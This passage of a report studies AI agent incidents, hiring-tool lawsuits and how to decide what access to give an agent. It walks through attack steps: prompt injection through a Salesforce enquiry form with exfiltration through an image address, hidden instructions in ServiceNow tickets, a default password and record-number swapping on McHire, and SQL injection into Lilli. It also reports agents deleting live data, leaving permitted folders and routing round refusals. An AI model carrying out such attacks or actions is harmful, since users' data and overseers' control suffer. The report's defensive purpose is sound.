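The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold draws on social media posts, location data and internet activity. The company disputes this. Its spokesman said it uses only information from candidates and its customers: "We do not scrape social media and the like" (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). Even if that is true, a score compiled from applications might still be a report under the Act. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued guidance that favoured the plaintiffs' reading, but later withdrew it.

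The case moved to a federal court in March 2026. The cost could be large because the plaintiffs seek $100 to $1,000 for each violation of the federal law and $10,000 for each violation of a similar California law. Whatever the court decides about Eightfold, an employer that buys such scores should find out whether applicants know about them and can correct the data behind them.

Other lawsuits may end without revealing what the software did. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, discuss two recent decisions in which employers were accused of using AI in hiring. They conclude that an employer can win even if the court never decides whether the employer used AI. A win for the employer is therefore not always evidence that its tool was fair.

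### Why a rejection seldom becomes an incident

People notice when a coding agent deletes a database, but a rejected applicant sees only an email that looks the same whether a recruiter read the application, a fixed rule excluded it or a model ranked it 250th. Applicants also can't see who else applied, so they can't tell from one rejection whether the tool treats a whole group unfairly.

Mobley began to suspect that software was involved when a rejection reached him at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, as he recalls in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The hour suggests automation, but it isn't evidence of AI, because an employer's own rule, such as one excluding people without a work permit, can also trigger a rejection email at night.

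Companies are also unlikely to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them themselves. There have been few lawsuits over hiring software, and experts have told reporters this may be because applicants don't know when employers use it.

None of the three general databases provides a dependable count of HR incidents. The OECD's monitor has a human-resources category, but its total would mostly measure news coverage. Counting the hiring cases in AIID and AIAAIC would require searching for them and reading each one. The agent registries are no substitute because they exclude most ranking systems.

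Even a careful count of incidents would be a poor measure of how many people these tools harm. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' counting rule, the Workday dispute is one incident. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. It is unknown how many of those its AI scored, but an error in one in 100,000 of those rejected applications would affect 11,000 of them and still count as one incident.

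Exposure is just as hard to measure. CNA cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, whereas the Eightfold plaintiffs say no more than 38% use AI to rank and match applicants. The higher figure could include assistants that draft job adverts but have no authority over applicants. Neither the number of decisions made with hiring tools nor the number that are harmful is known, so a low incident count isn't evidence that these tools are safer than coding agents.

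### The McDonald's applicant records

Hiring systems also hold a great deal of personal data, which an outsider can reach without influencing any decision. Many McDonald's restaurants recruit through McHire, a website on which Olivia, a chatbot from the company Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked for weaknesses in it. They tried to manipulate the chatbot and got nowhere, then turned to the website around it:

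1. They found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and guessed the username and password "123456". This made them administrators of a test restaurant.
2. They applied for a job at that restaurant and examined the request that their browser sent to fetch the application. It contained a number of about 64 million that identified the applicant.
3. They changed the number to a lower one, and the server returned a different applicant's details.

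The researchers could see names, email addresses, phone numbers and chat records, as well as tokens that would have let them sign in as the applicants. Roughly 64 million records were within reach. Headlines reported this as a leak of 64 million people's data, but some people may have had several records, and the researchers opened very few. Paradox.ai said that the researchers had viewed seven, five of which contained personal information, and that nobody else had used the account.

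Paradox.ai accepted responsibility, saying it should have closed the test account, which nobody had signed in to since 2019. McDonald's called the weakness "unacceptable" and blamed Paradox.ai, its supplier. Paradox.ai disabled the password within hours of the researchers' report and fixed the server by the next day.

The weak password let the researchers in, and a missing check on the server turned access to one test restaurant into access to everyone's records. The model caused neither fault. A plain web form with the same account behind it would have exposed the same contact details, although it would not have collected conversations. McHire is therefore a poor example of an AI failure under AIID's test of whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The exposure still matters to buyers, who have to protect applicants' data whatever the cause.

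### The database behind McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. In March 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, announced that its AI agent had gained access to Lilli's live database within two hours, without a password. The agent found public documentation for the system's interfaces, 22 of which required no sign-in. One of those was open to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a program runs part of a user's input as a database command. Lilli's developers had protected the values that users supplied but not the field names, so the agent could insert commands in the names.

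CodeWall reported that it could reach 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey replied that it had fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed clients' confidential information. Both accounts can be true if CodeWall counted messages without reading them. Outsiders can't check either account, and CodeWall sells the kind of testing it described.

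The flaw was conventional, but one consequence was specific to AI. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and CodeWall said it could have changed them. An attacker with that access could have altered the advice that thousands of consultants received without touching the program's code. A company that reviews its code for unauthorised changes might miss this, so it needs to monitor its prompts too.

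### Attacks on agents in Salesforce and ServiceNow

ForcedLeak, by contrast, did depend on a model following hostile instructions. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's contacts and sales, and its Agentforce agents can read and act on those records. The security company Noma demonstrated the attack in 2025:

1. The attacker fills in a public enquiry form on a company's website and puts instructions in the description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. Salesforce saves the form as a possible sale.
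2. An employee asks the agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent reads the hidden instructions and collects details of other customers from the CRM.
3. As in EchoLeak, the details leave in the web address of an image.

The software allowed connections only to approved domains, but one of them had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Salesforce took the domain back and, in September 2025, began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma did not identify any victims.

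ServiceNow, whose software handles support tickets and other internal requests, responded differently to a similar finding. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed that a junior employee could hide instructions in a ticket for ServiceNow's Now Assist agents. When a senior colleague asked a harmless agent to read the ticket, that agent could get a more powerful one to carry out the instructions with the senior colleague's permissions. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Customers who want to prevent this have to change their settings, for example by requiring approval for powerful agents and separating them from agents that read tickets.

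### Inspecting an enterprise tool

An employer can measure a hiring tool's authority by reviewing its last few hundred decisions. Two counts matter: how many low-scoring applications a person opened before the rejection went out, and how often recruiters advanced someone the tool had rated poorly. If both are near zero, the tool is making the decisions, even if the contract requires human oversight.

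To look for a disadvantage, the employer compares selection rates, the share of each group that advances. Suppose 60 of 200 applicants under 40 advance (30%), and 18 of 100 applicants 40 or older do (18%). The ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. US guidelines on race and sex treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the same arithmetic works for age. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant experience. Calculating the ratio separately for the tool's scores and the recruiters' choices shows where the gap arises. Lin suggested using graduation years if the employer doesn't have applicants' ages.

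A paired test gives more direct evidence. In a test system, the tester submits two applications that differ only in the graduation year or an employment gap, and compares their scores. One pair could be unrepresentative, so the tester should repeat this with many different applications. The employer should also keep each score and the settings that produced it, in case it has to explain a rejection years later.

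For stored data, an auditor can list every account with access to the records, including the supplier's own and any test accounts, and close any that are unused. With the supplier's permission, the auditor can then create two applicants, sign in as one and request the other's record by changing the number in the request, which the server should refuse. An employer can also delete old applications to limit the damage from flaws it misses.

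An agent connected to a CRM or a ticketing system needs a different inspection. The buyer should list every form, mailbox and ticket queue through which a stranger's text can reach the agent, and find out whose permissions it uses when it acts. A tester can then submit an enquiry that tells the agent to add an invented customer's phone number to its reply, and ask an employee to process the enquiry. The test should also cover any other agents it can call. In tests by Wang and colleagues, five models caused no harm when the program tracked data flows, whereas checks that looked for particular wording in an action let some rephrased attacks through. A buyer can ask whether the product tracks customer data in this way after the agent has read it, and who checks the list of approved domains for expired ones.

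## Testing whether access explains the pattern

Coding agents appear most often in the agent catalogs, and they also have some of the broadest access. This fits the idea that access causes incidents, but heavy use and frequent public complaints could put them first even if access made no difference. Separating these explanations requires either good figures on how much people use each type or experiments that change one factor at a time.

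### How the type with more incidents can be the safer one

The number of incidents on record for a deployment type is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harm rate per use × share of harmful events recorded

Wider use creates more opportunities for harm. If the access explanation is right, broader access also raises the harm rate. Publicity and more publishing by a vendor than by its competitors both raise the share of harmful events that reach a database.

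Some invented figures show how these quantities can mislead:

| | Coding agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 50 million | 5 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share recorded | 4% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 4 |

The coding agent has ten times as many recorded incidents as the email assistant, but the email assistant causes harm four times as often per use. Dividing recorded incidents by uses does not reveal this difference, because people are four times as likely to report a failure by the coding agent. Both products have 0.8 recorded incidents per million uses.

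Deletions are easy to notice, so broader access could raise the share of harmful events that are recorded, as well as the harm rate itself. Companies may also give the most access to the tools they use most. A simple comparison of counts mixes these effects.

### What usage figures allow

The most detailed usage figures in the incident research are for chat assistants. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. AIID's records for 2025 name ChatGPT in 35 incidents, or about one for every 24 million weekly users in December. The same team estimates that assistants gave harmful replies about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million US conversations that year, so this ratio isn't a harm rate and mostly reflects how seldom such harm reaches a database.

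User numbers are even less informative for agents, because one person may run a single task in a month while another leaves dozens running overnight. A more useful denominator would be the number of tasks by deployment type and access level, such as the number of coding sessions in which the agent could delete live data. Developers' figures on what people use agents for could provide the counts by deployment type, but a breakdown by subject wouldn't show which credentials the agents held.

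None of the agent catalogs discussed here has a count of total uses, so they can't supply a harm rate per use for coding, email or browser agents. A company can estimate one from its own logs if it records what each session could access. Even then, if 1,000 sessions with live credentials caused no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions.

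### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working with such poor data. It starts with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For a coding agent, the question could be how many sessions with write access to a live database destroy live records each quarter.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurement is best. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains and reports that the evidence can't support an estimate. Otherwise, the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

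| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Targeted measures |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

The main worked example concerns US conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The estimate has three steps:

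1. The team estimated the number of Americans using any chat assistant each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and its share of users in the United States. The result rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. It applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to these users. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. It multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests, which it put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

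Harmful conversations therefore rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations with a harmful reply fell from about 60% to 33%. The team classifies the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Its simulation, which allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, gave a 58.6% chance that the trend was mitigating, 31.6% that it was unclassifiable and 9.8% that it was escalating.

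The raw counts would have supported the opposite conclusion. Including the duplicates and composite stories that the team later removed, matching records rose from 2 to 12 in AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor.

The estimate's weak point is OpenAI's test data. The same user numbers go into both harm and exposure and largely cancel out, so the estimated fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's measurements of its own models. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, and the team had to assume that competitors' assistants performed equally well. The direction of the trend is more believable than the 4 million figure.

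The method also compares time periods rather than products. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable reporting bias cancels out when an analyst compares one year with the next. It would not cancel out between a coding agent and a hiring tool, because people report failures of the two so differently. For several other questions, the team could not establish even a trend. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported.

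### A falling ratio of incidents to usage

Insurers want an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a rough one for the most advanced AI models as a whole. Their incident index averages AIID records, lawsuits, and safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index averages ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, daily messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight.

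Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. With any one data series left out, the ratio still fell, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two series.

This is reasonable evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence that the technology became safer. Trout and colleagues have only three yearly figures, some with missing data, and they suspect that reporting has become less complete as AI failures have become routine. Less complete reporting would lower the ratio even if harm per use stayed the same. The incident index also mixes actual harm with allegations and with misuse that the companies blocked, for example by banning accounts. The lead author works for the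 Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in showing that agents are insurable, although the report discloses these biases.

The ratio also can't be used to compare deployment types. Most of the usage series measure consumer use, and the lawsuit series leaves out non-generative hiring algorithms. If ordinary chat grew much faster than agent use, the overall ratio would fall even if agents had become no safer. The ratio doesn't give an absolute rate either, because both indices measure growth since 2023.

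### Autonomy and harm in the Agent Incident Registry

The registry of Kumar and colleagues has no usable data on access, but it labels autonomy, which appears to offer a more direct test. Among the 336 records in which a generative system took the action, the share with realized harm was 8% for both assistants and systems that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This looks like strong evidence that giving an agent more autonomy causes harm.

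Most of the rise comes from how the records reached the registry. Each cell in the table gives the records with realized harm and the total:

| How the event became public | Assistant | Needed approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 24 / 35 | 17 / 17 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 16 / 17 | 13 / 16 |
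| Weakness disclosed to the vendor | 1 / 57 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 74 | 1 / 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 / 19 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 43 | 1 / 6 |
| All | 7 / 83 | 2 / 25 | 40 / 169 | 32 / 59 |

Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 92% of the assistant records but only 44% of the fully autonomous ones. Disclosures and demonstrations almost never involve a victim, so few assistant records show realized harm, however risky assistants really are.

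Standardization corrects for this difference in mix. For each autonomy level, it averages the share of realized harm across the rows, using the same row weights for every level. Kumar and colleagues did this for their full catalog, using its overall mix as the weights. The resulting shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which no longer rise steadily with autonomy.

Those four figures cover all 487 records, including vehicles, so they aren't directly comparable with the original 8% to 54%. The same calculation on the 336 records in the table gives 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Fully autonomous systems still have the highest figure, but two records, one disclosure and one demonstration, contribute 6 of their 32 percentage points. The figure for systems that needed approval is even less reliable because it depends on two events.

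This does not prove that autonomy is harmless. How an event became public almost determines whether it involved realized harm, so standardizing on it can also remove a real effect. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, more of their records will be accidents, and the calculation removes that difference along with the bias. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the class of disclosure as a diagnostic, not a causal adjustment. The registry data are not enough to determine whether autonomy is harmful, and autonomy is only loosely related to access.

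### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

An experiment avoids the problem of missing denominators, because the researcher decides how many sessions to run. Wang and colleagues treat each incident report as a claim about cause. According to the claim, an agent doing a task T in an environment with a hazard H takes an action that leads to a harm h. For a model M, the effect of the hazard is:

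τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here Pr[h | do(H)] is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and Pr[h | do(¬H)] is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" means the experimenter sets the hazard directly, so its presence doesn't depend on other things that may accompany it in real companies, such as careless staff. If 6 of 20 sessions end in harm with the hazard and none of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points.

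For the comparison to be fair, the two versions must differ only in the hazard. Before testing any model, the team's software ran an agent scripted to act recklessly, which had to cause harm in the incident version but not in any control. The software also compared the files, tools and instructions in the two versions. A model from a different company than the builder's then reviewed whether an agent working normally would encounter the hazard, and whether the builder had added any pressure or hint that was not in the report.

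In the rebuilt Replit deletion, for example, the agent works in an isolated container under instructions that declare a code freeze. A simulated user reports that the search for executives in a demonstration application is broken. The preview, test and live versions share one database, as a project file documents, and the test setup recreates the table of executives. If the agent repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work, it wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the agent has the same task and the same reason to run the tests, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database. After each session, code checks whether the live records still exist, without relying on the agent's own account.

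Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report's claim that the shared database caused the deletions. But results differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in its main sessions or in 60 further ones, GPT-5.6-sol caused none in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of three. The other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, therefore probably made most of the deletions.

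### Results across 108 rebuilds

The team built 108 such experiments from 96 incidents and ran each of five models three times in every version. The last column covers the 19 rebuilds in which an agent took a serious step that no check limited:

| Model | Harm with the hazard | Harm in controls | Harm with the hazard, unchecked authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 43% |
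| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 43% |

GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%). Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The agents rarely caused harm when no hazard was present, so the hazards account for nearly all of the harm.

Differences between the rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This suggests that the setup around an agent deserves at least as much of a buyer's attention as the choice of model. However, the 2% figure covers only these five models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the team tested later, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the rebuilds, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. That comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter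 had returned empty replies on another 30 rebuilds.

The team reran the harmful step, changing one element each time, and the results also suggest why agents took it. In 118 of 208 harmful sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task asked for the step (63 sessions) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53). Some sessions had both. In another 42 sessions, the agent saw the hazard and went ahead anyway. Access made all these mistakes possible, but it doesn't explain on its own why agents made them.

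The team found something similar when it partly rebuilt the Hugging Face incident. It put 70 agents on an isolated network with a shared message board and gave half of them a task they could not finish without a missing key. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help there. When the team changed only that entry, so that the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running and they could reach it.

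### How far the rebuilds can be trusted

The five models caused no harm in 51 of the 108 rebuilds during the main runs. By the team's statistical test, 32 rebuilds clearly supported the reported cause and 23 were suggestive. The other 2 had no control. When the team returned to the 51 rebuilds without harm, older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of them with no other change, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. Another 16 produced harm after the team made changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing detail about the product.

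With these additions, 89% of the rebuilds reproduced the reported harm. This headline figure counts every rebuild in which some model caused the harm at some point, so it is not a success rate for current models. Repeated attempts also give a rebuild more chances to reproduce the harm, although the team made the same changes to the controls.

The 12 remaining failures include cloud versions of the deletions at Amazon and DataTalks.Club, two of the best-known cases. The public reports include the destructive command but little of the session that led to it, so the team had to guess the context. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence that a report is wrong.

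AI models did most of the work of finding, labelling and rebuilding incidents, and their judgment affects individual results. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the overall harm rate was similar, with 11 harmful sessions out of 30 compared with 11 out of 33. But the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated, so the totals are more reliable than the verdict on any single incident. In 7 rebuilds, no control passed the check that it differed from the rebuild only in the hazard, so something other than the hazard may have caused part of the effect measured there.

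Simulated tools may also behave differently from real products. The team ran ten of the rebuilds involving destructive actions in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the rebuild of the iCloud deletion. In the Replit rebuild, both asked for permission instead of changing the database. The same models caused harm about as often in the team's own test program, in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions, which is some reassurance about the simulation.

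The main limitation in testing the access explanation is that the team removed hazards and did not vary access levels. In the Replit control, it changed the database that the tests used, not the agent's ability to run commands. The rebuilt Medicare portal comes closer to varying access, because the saved sign-in was a form of access. Some of the team's tests of defences also narrowed what an agent could reach, but the published totals combine these with tests of spending caps and lists of permitted actions.

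It is still unclear how much harm comes from access beyond what the task needs. To measure this, a researcher could keep the model, task and hazard the same and randomly assign the agent either a key limited to the task or the kind of broad key that companies often leave within its reach. The researcher would need to record how many tasks the agent finished as well as how often it caused harm, because the limited key might reduce harm only by preventing the agent from doing its work.

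### What a person can stop or undo

Access determines which mistakes are possible, but a mistake does less damage if someone can interrupt or reverse it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied this in 695 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC. They sorted breakdowns between people and AI systems into 12 kinds, such as a user being unable to see what the agent is doing, or having no way to repair the result. They also labelled each incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each step (453 incidents) or high autonomy if the agent worked alone between a person's checks (242).

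All 12 kinds of breakdown occurred at both low and high autonomy, so keeping a person involved did not rule any of them out. In one low-autonomy case, a German man's Alexa started playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was away. He could not stop it from his phone, and his neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. In a high-autonomy case, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

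Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company deploys an agent, not only on the model. In one of their cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. If the payment step had required his approval, the same agent with the same card could only have proposed the purchase.

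The conclusion comes from comparing different incidents, not from running one model under different settings. High-autonomy cases make up 35% of the collection, but 50% of the cases in which users couldn't see what the agent was doing and 44% of those in which users lacked control. These shares don't measure risk, because they come from published cases. Part of the difference also follows from the definition, since an agent counts as highly autonomous when it works without a person at each step. The researchers also couldn't code approval rules separately, because the reports lacked detail.

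The experiment with narrow and broad keys could test this too. Half the agents in each group would work on a copy that a person could restore, and the researcher would compare the damage immediately after each session with the damage left an hour later. Agents with broad keys might delete just as much in both halves but cause lasting losses only in the half without a restorable copy.

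## Deciding what access to give a new deployment

There is no direct test of how much harm narrower access prevents, so a company about to deploy an agent has to rely on case reports, tests of particular defences and its own reasoning about what each permission allows. The eight steps below present that evidence in an order a reviewer can follow.

In this invented example, a wholesaler has 300 applicants for a warehouse manager's job and wants an HR assistant to read their CVs, record a score for each and email replies. To save time, the office manager connects the assistant through her own logins.

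### 1. List every tool and credential

The reviewer writes down each tool, the credential behind it and everything that credential allows. The manager's HR login opens applicants' records, but also employees' salaries and sick notes. Her mailbox login lets the assistant read and delete all her mail and send messages from her account. The assistant can also open web pages, because some applicants link to a portfolio.

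The evidence for this step comes from cases rather than experiments. At PocketOS, the key used to delete the database was meant for managing a web domain, so a list of its intended uses would not have shown that it could delete the database. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described a related problem in which agents stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use but did more than they had been asked.

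A restriction should count on the list only if software enforces it. One coding agent in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection used a relative file path to leave its permitted folder, then changed files in a separate project.

### 2. List every source of untrusted content

For the HR assistant, these sources are the CVs, the applicants' emails and their portfolio pages. The assistant's stored notes are also a source, since text from a CV can end up in them. So are the descriptions of add-on tools, which the model reads before using the tools. In the rebuilds by Wang and colleagues, malicious or altered components caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model, and no other cause had a higher rate.

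Some applicants already try to influence screening software. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text in about 1% of them. At that rate, about three of the wholesaler's applicants would have hidden text in their CVs. The figure doesn't show how many of these attempts led to an interview.

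More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction. They typically listed skills or experience in type too small or too pale for a person to see. A filter for injected instructions looks for text that reads like a command, so it can easily miss the words "forklift licence" in white type. General-purpose detectors also did poorly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues because a CV contains so much ordinary text. Their own detectors, which hireEZ now uses, compare the visible page with the text that software extracts from it. The wholesaler could use such a check to send suspicious CVs to a person.

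No filter of this kind can prevent a failure that involves no attacker. Suppose two applicants are called Sam Taylor and the assistant records one's score on the other's file. Both CVs are honest, so there is nothing for the filter to detect. Most of the real-world harms that Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no attacker.

### 3. Mark actions that cannot be undone

For each action, the reviewer works out who could reverse it, how, and how quickly. The manager can easily remove a new note from a record, but she can restore an overwritten score only if the HR system keeps earlier versions. She can't recall an email that an applicant has already read. Changing a rejected applicant's status back may not undo the rejection, because by then the applicant may have taken another job or the manager may have filled the post.

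A backup doesn't make an action reversible if the agent can also delete the backup, as the agent at PocketOS did. The reviewer should therefore restore a test record before accepting that a deletion is reversible.

### 4. Remove or split access

Access the job doesn't need is the easiest to remove. The manager can open portfolios herself, so the assistant loses its web browser. It also gets a key that covers only this vacancy, instead of using her HR login.

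The rest is harder because the assistant still reads private data, processes strangers' text and sends email, which together make a data leak possible. Splitting the work between separate sessions breaks that combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes CV screening among its case studies and applies a design called map-reduce to it. For the wholesaler it could work as follows:

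1. Software gives each CV to a fresh model session that has no tools.
2. The session fills in a form with fixed choices, such as years of experience, whether the applicant has a forklift licence, and a score from 1 to 5.
3. Ordinary software checks that each answer is one of the permitted values and adds it to that applicant's record.

A hidden instruction can still change its own applicant's form, but it can't reach another record or send an email. The form should have no free-text box, because the box could carry an instruction to the session that drafts replies.

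Wang and colleagues tested defences taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes. For some of them, the team also built a variant that tried to get the same harmful action past the defence in another form. The table adds together the results for five models:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with a variant designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
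| Checks on tools, such as permitted lists, narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each row covers different incidents, so the percentages are not a strict ranking. The second row also mixes strong and weak controls. Many of the failures happened because a check tested the form of an action. In one rebuild, a check searched outgoing messages for account balances, and the variant got the balances out in an attached spreadsheet. A key that can't open staff records doesn't have this weakness, because rewording doesn't change what the key can open.

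Data-flow tracking labels information when the agent reads it and checks the label when the agent tries to send something. The wholesaler's software could label everything from Sam Taylor's file and block it from emails to anyone else outside the company. This would prevent a leak, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from giving Sam Taylor the wrong score.

### When missing access is the problem

Cutting access can also make an agent worse at its job. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) followed Claude Code through eight database incidents at a large technology company. Five depended on many processes using the live database at once. In all five, the agent lacked information it needed, such as which process was blocking another, and its first explanation was wrong. Missing access was the only thing limiting the agent in one of these cases, and in the other four the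 agent also made a reasoning error.

The agent could write database queries but needed a person to run them, and the evidence had often disappeared by the time the results came back. In one incident, this restriction on reading led the agent to change the production system: it wrote a small monitoring program and released it there just to see what was happening.

Pinto directed the agent and classified the incidents himself, and he had no comparison in which the agent had more access. Eight incidents in one system can't establish how common the problem is. An open-weights model did most of the work, and a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors. His evidence mainly supports keeping read access and gives little reason to let an agent delete things. He recommends a read-only connection that records every query, inside the company's existing security controls.

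The HR assistant needs the same kind of compromise when it proposes interview times. Without any calendar access, it would suggest hours when the interviewers are busy. It doesn't need to know that one of them has a hospital appointment, so the wholesaler gives it a view that shows only "free" or "busy".

Narrow access also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability. If staff fall behind on that work, they may turn the sandbox off.

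### 5. Place confirmations

Requiring user approval worked every time in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but the simulated user never made a careless decision. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of tasks with approval (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), while the other four models completed a larger share with approval. Since the two groups contained different tasks, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring approval.

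People approve permission requests too easily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the program's requests. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue.

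The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user to judge it.

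An automated check could support the manager, but it will miss some harmful actions. Even after improvements, Anthropic's check missed 7% of the deliberately hostile actions used to test it, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining requests cover the dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated a payment agent whose user became more careless with each request. When the requests covered only amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that needed no approval. Splitting one payment into small ones always worked unless the program also limited the total. The wholesaler faces the same problem if it requires approval for any email to more than 50 people, because the assistant could send 300 separate emails. A daily sending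 limit would prevent this.

Acknowledgements that use a fixed template can go out without the manager's approval, but she needs to approve interview invitations, rejections and offers, in batches small enough to read. The right batch size is a guess, though the testers' results suggest that 280 rejections are too many to approve in one sitting.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the program's own warning before the model's description, since a model can describe a dangerous action in reassuring terms. The HR system, rather than the model, should therefore write the request, and include the applicant's full name, the address on file, the complete message and a warning if another applicant has the same name. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a refusal needs to block the outcome as well as the tool.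 For example, an agent refused permission to email a rejection could send it in a calendar invitation instead.

### Warnings that name the hazard

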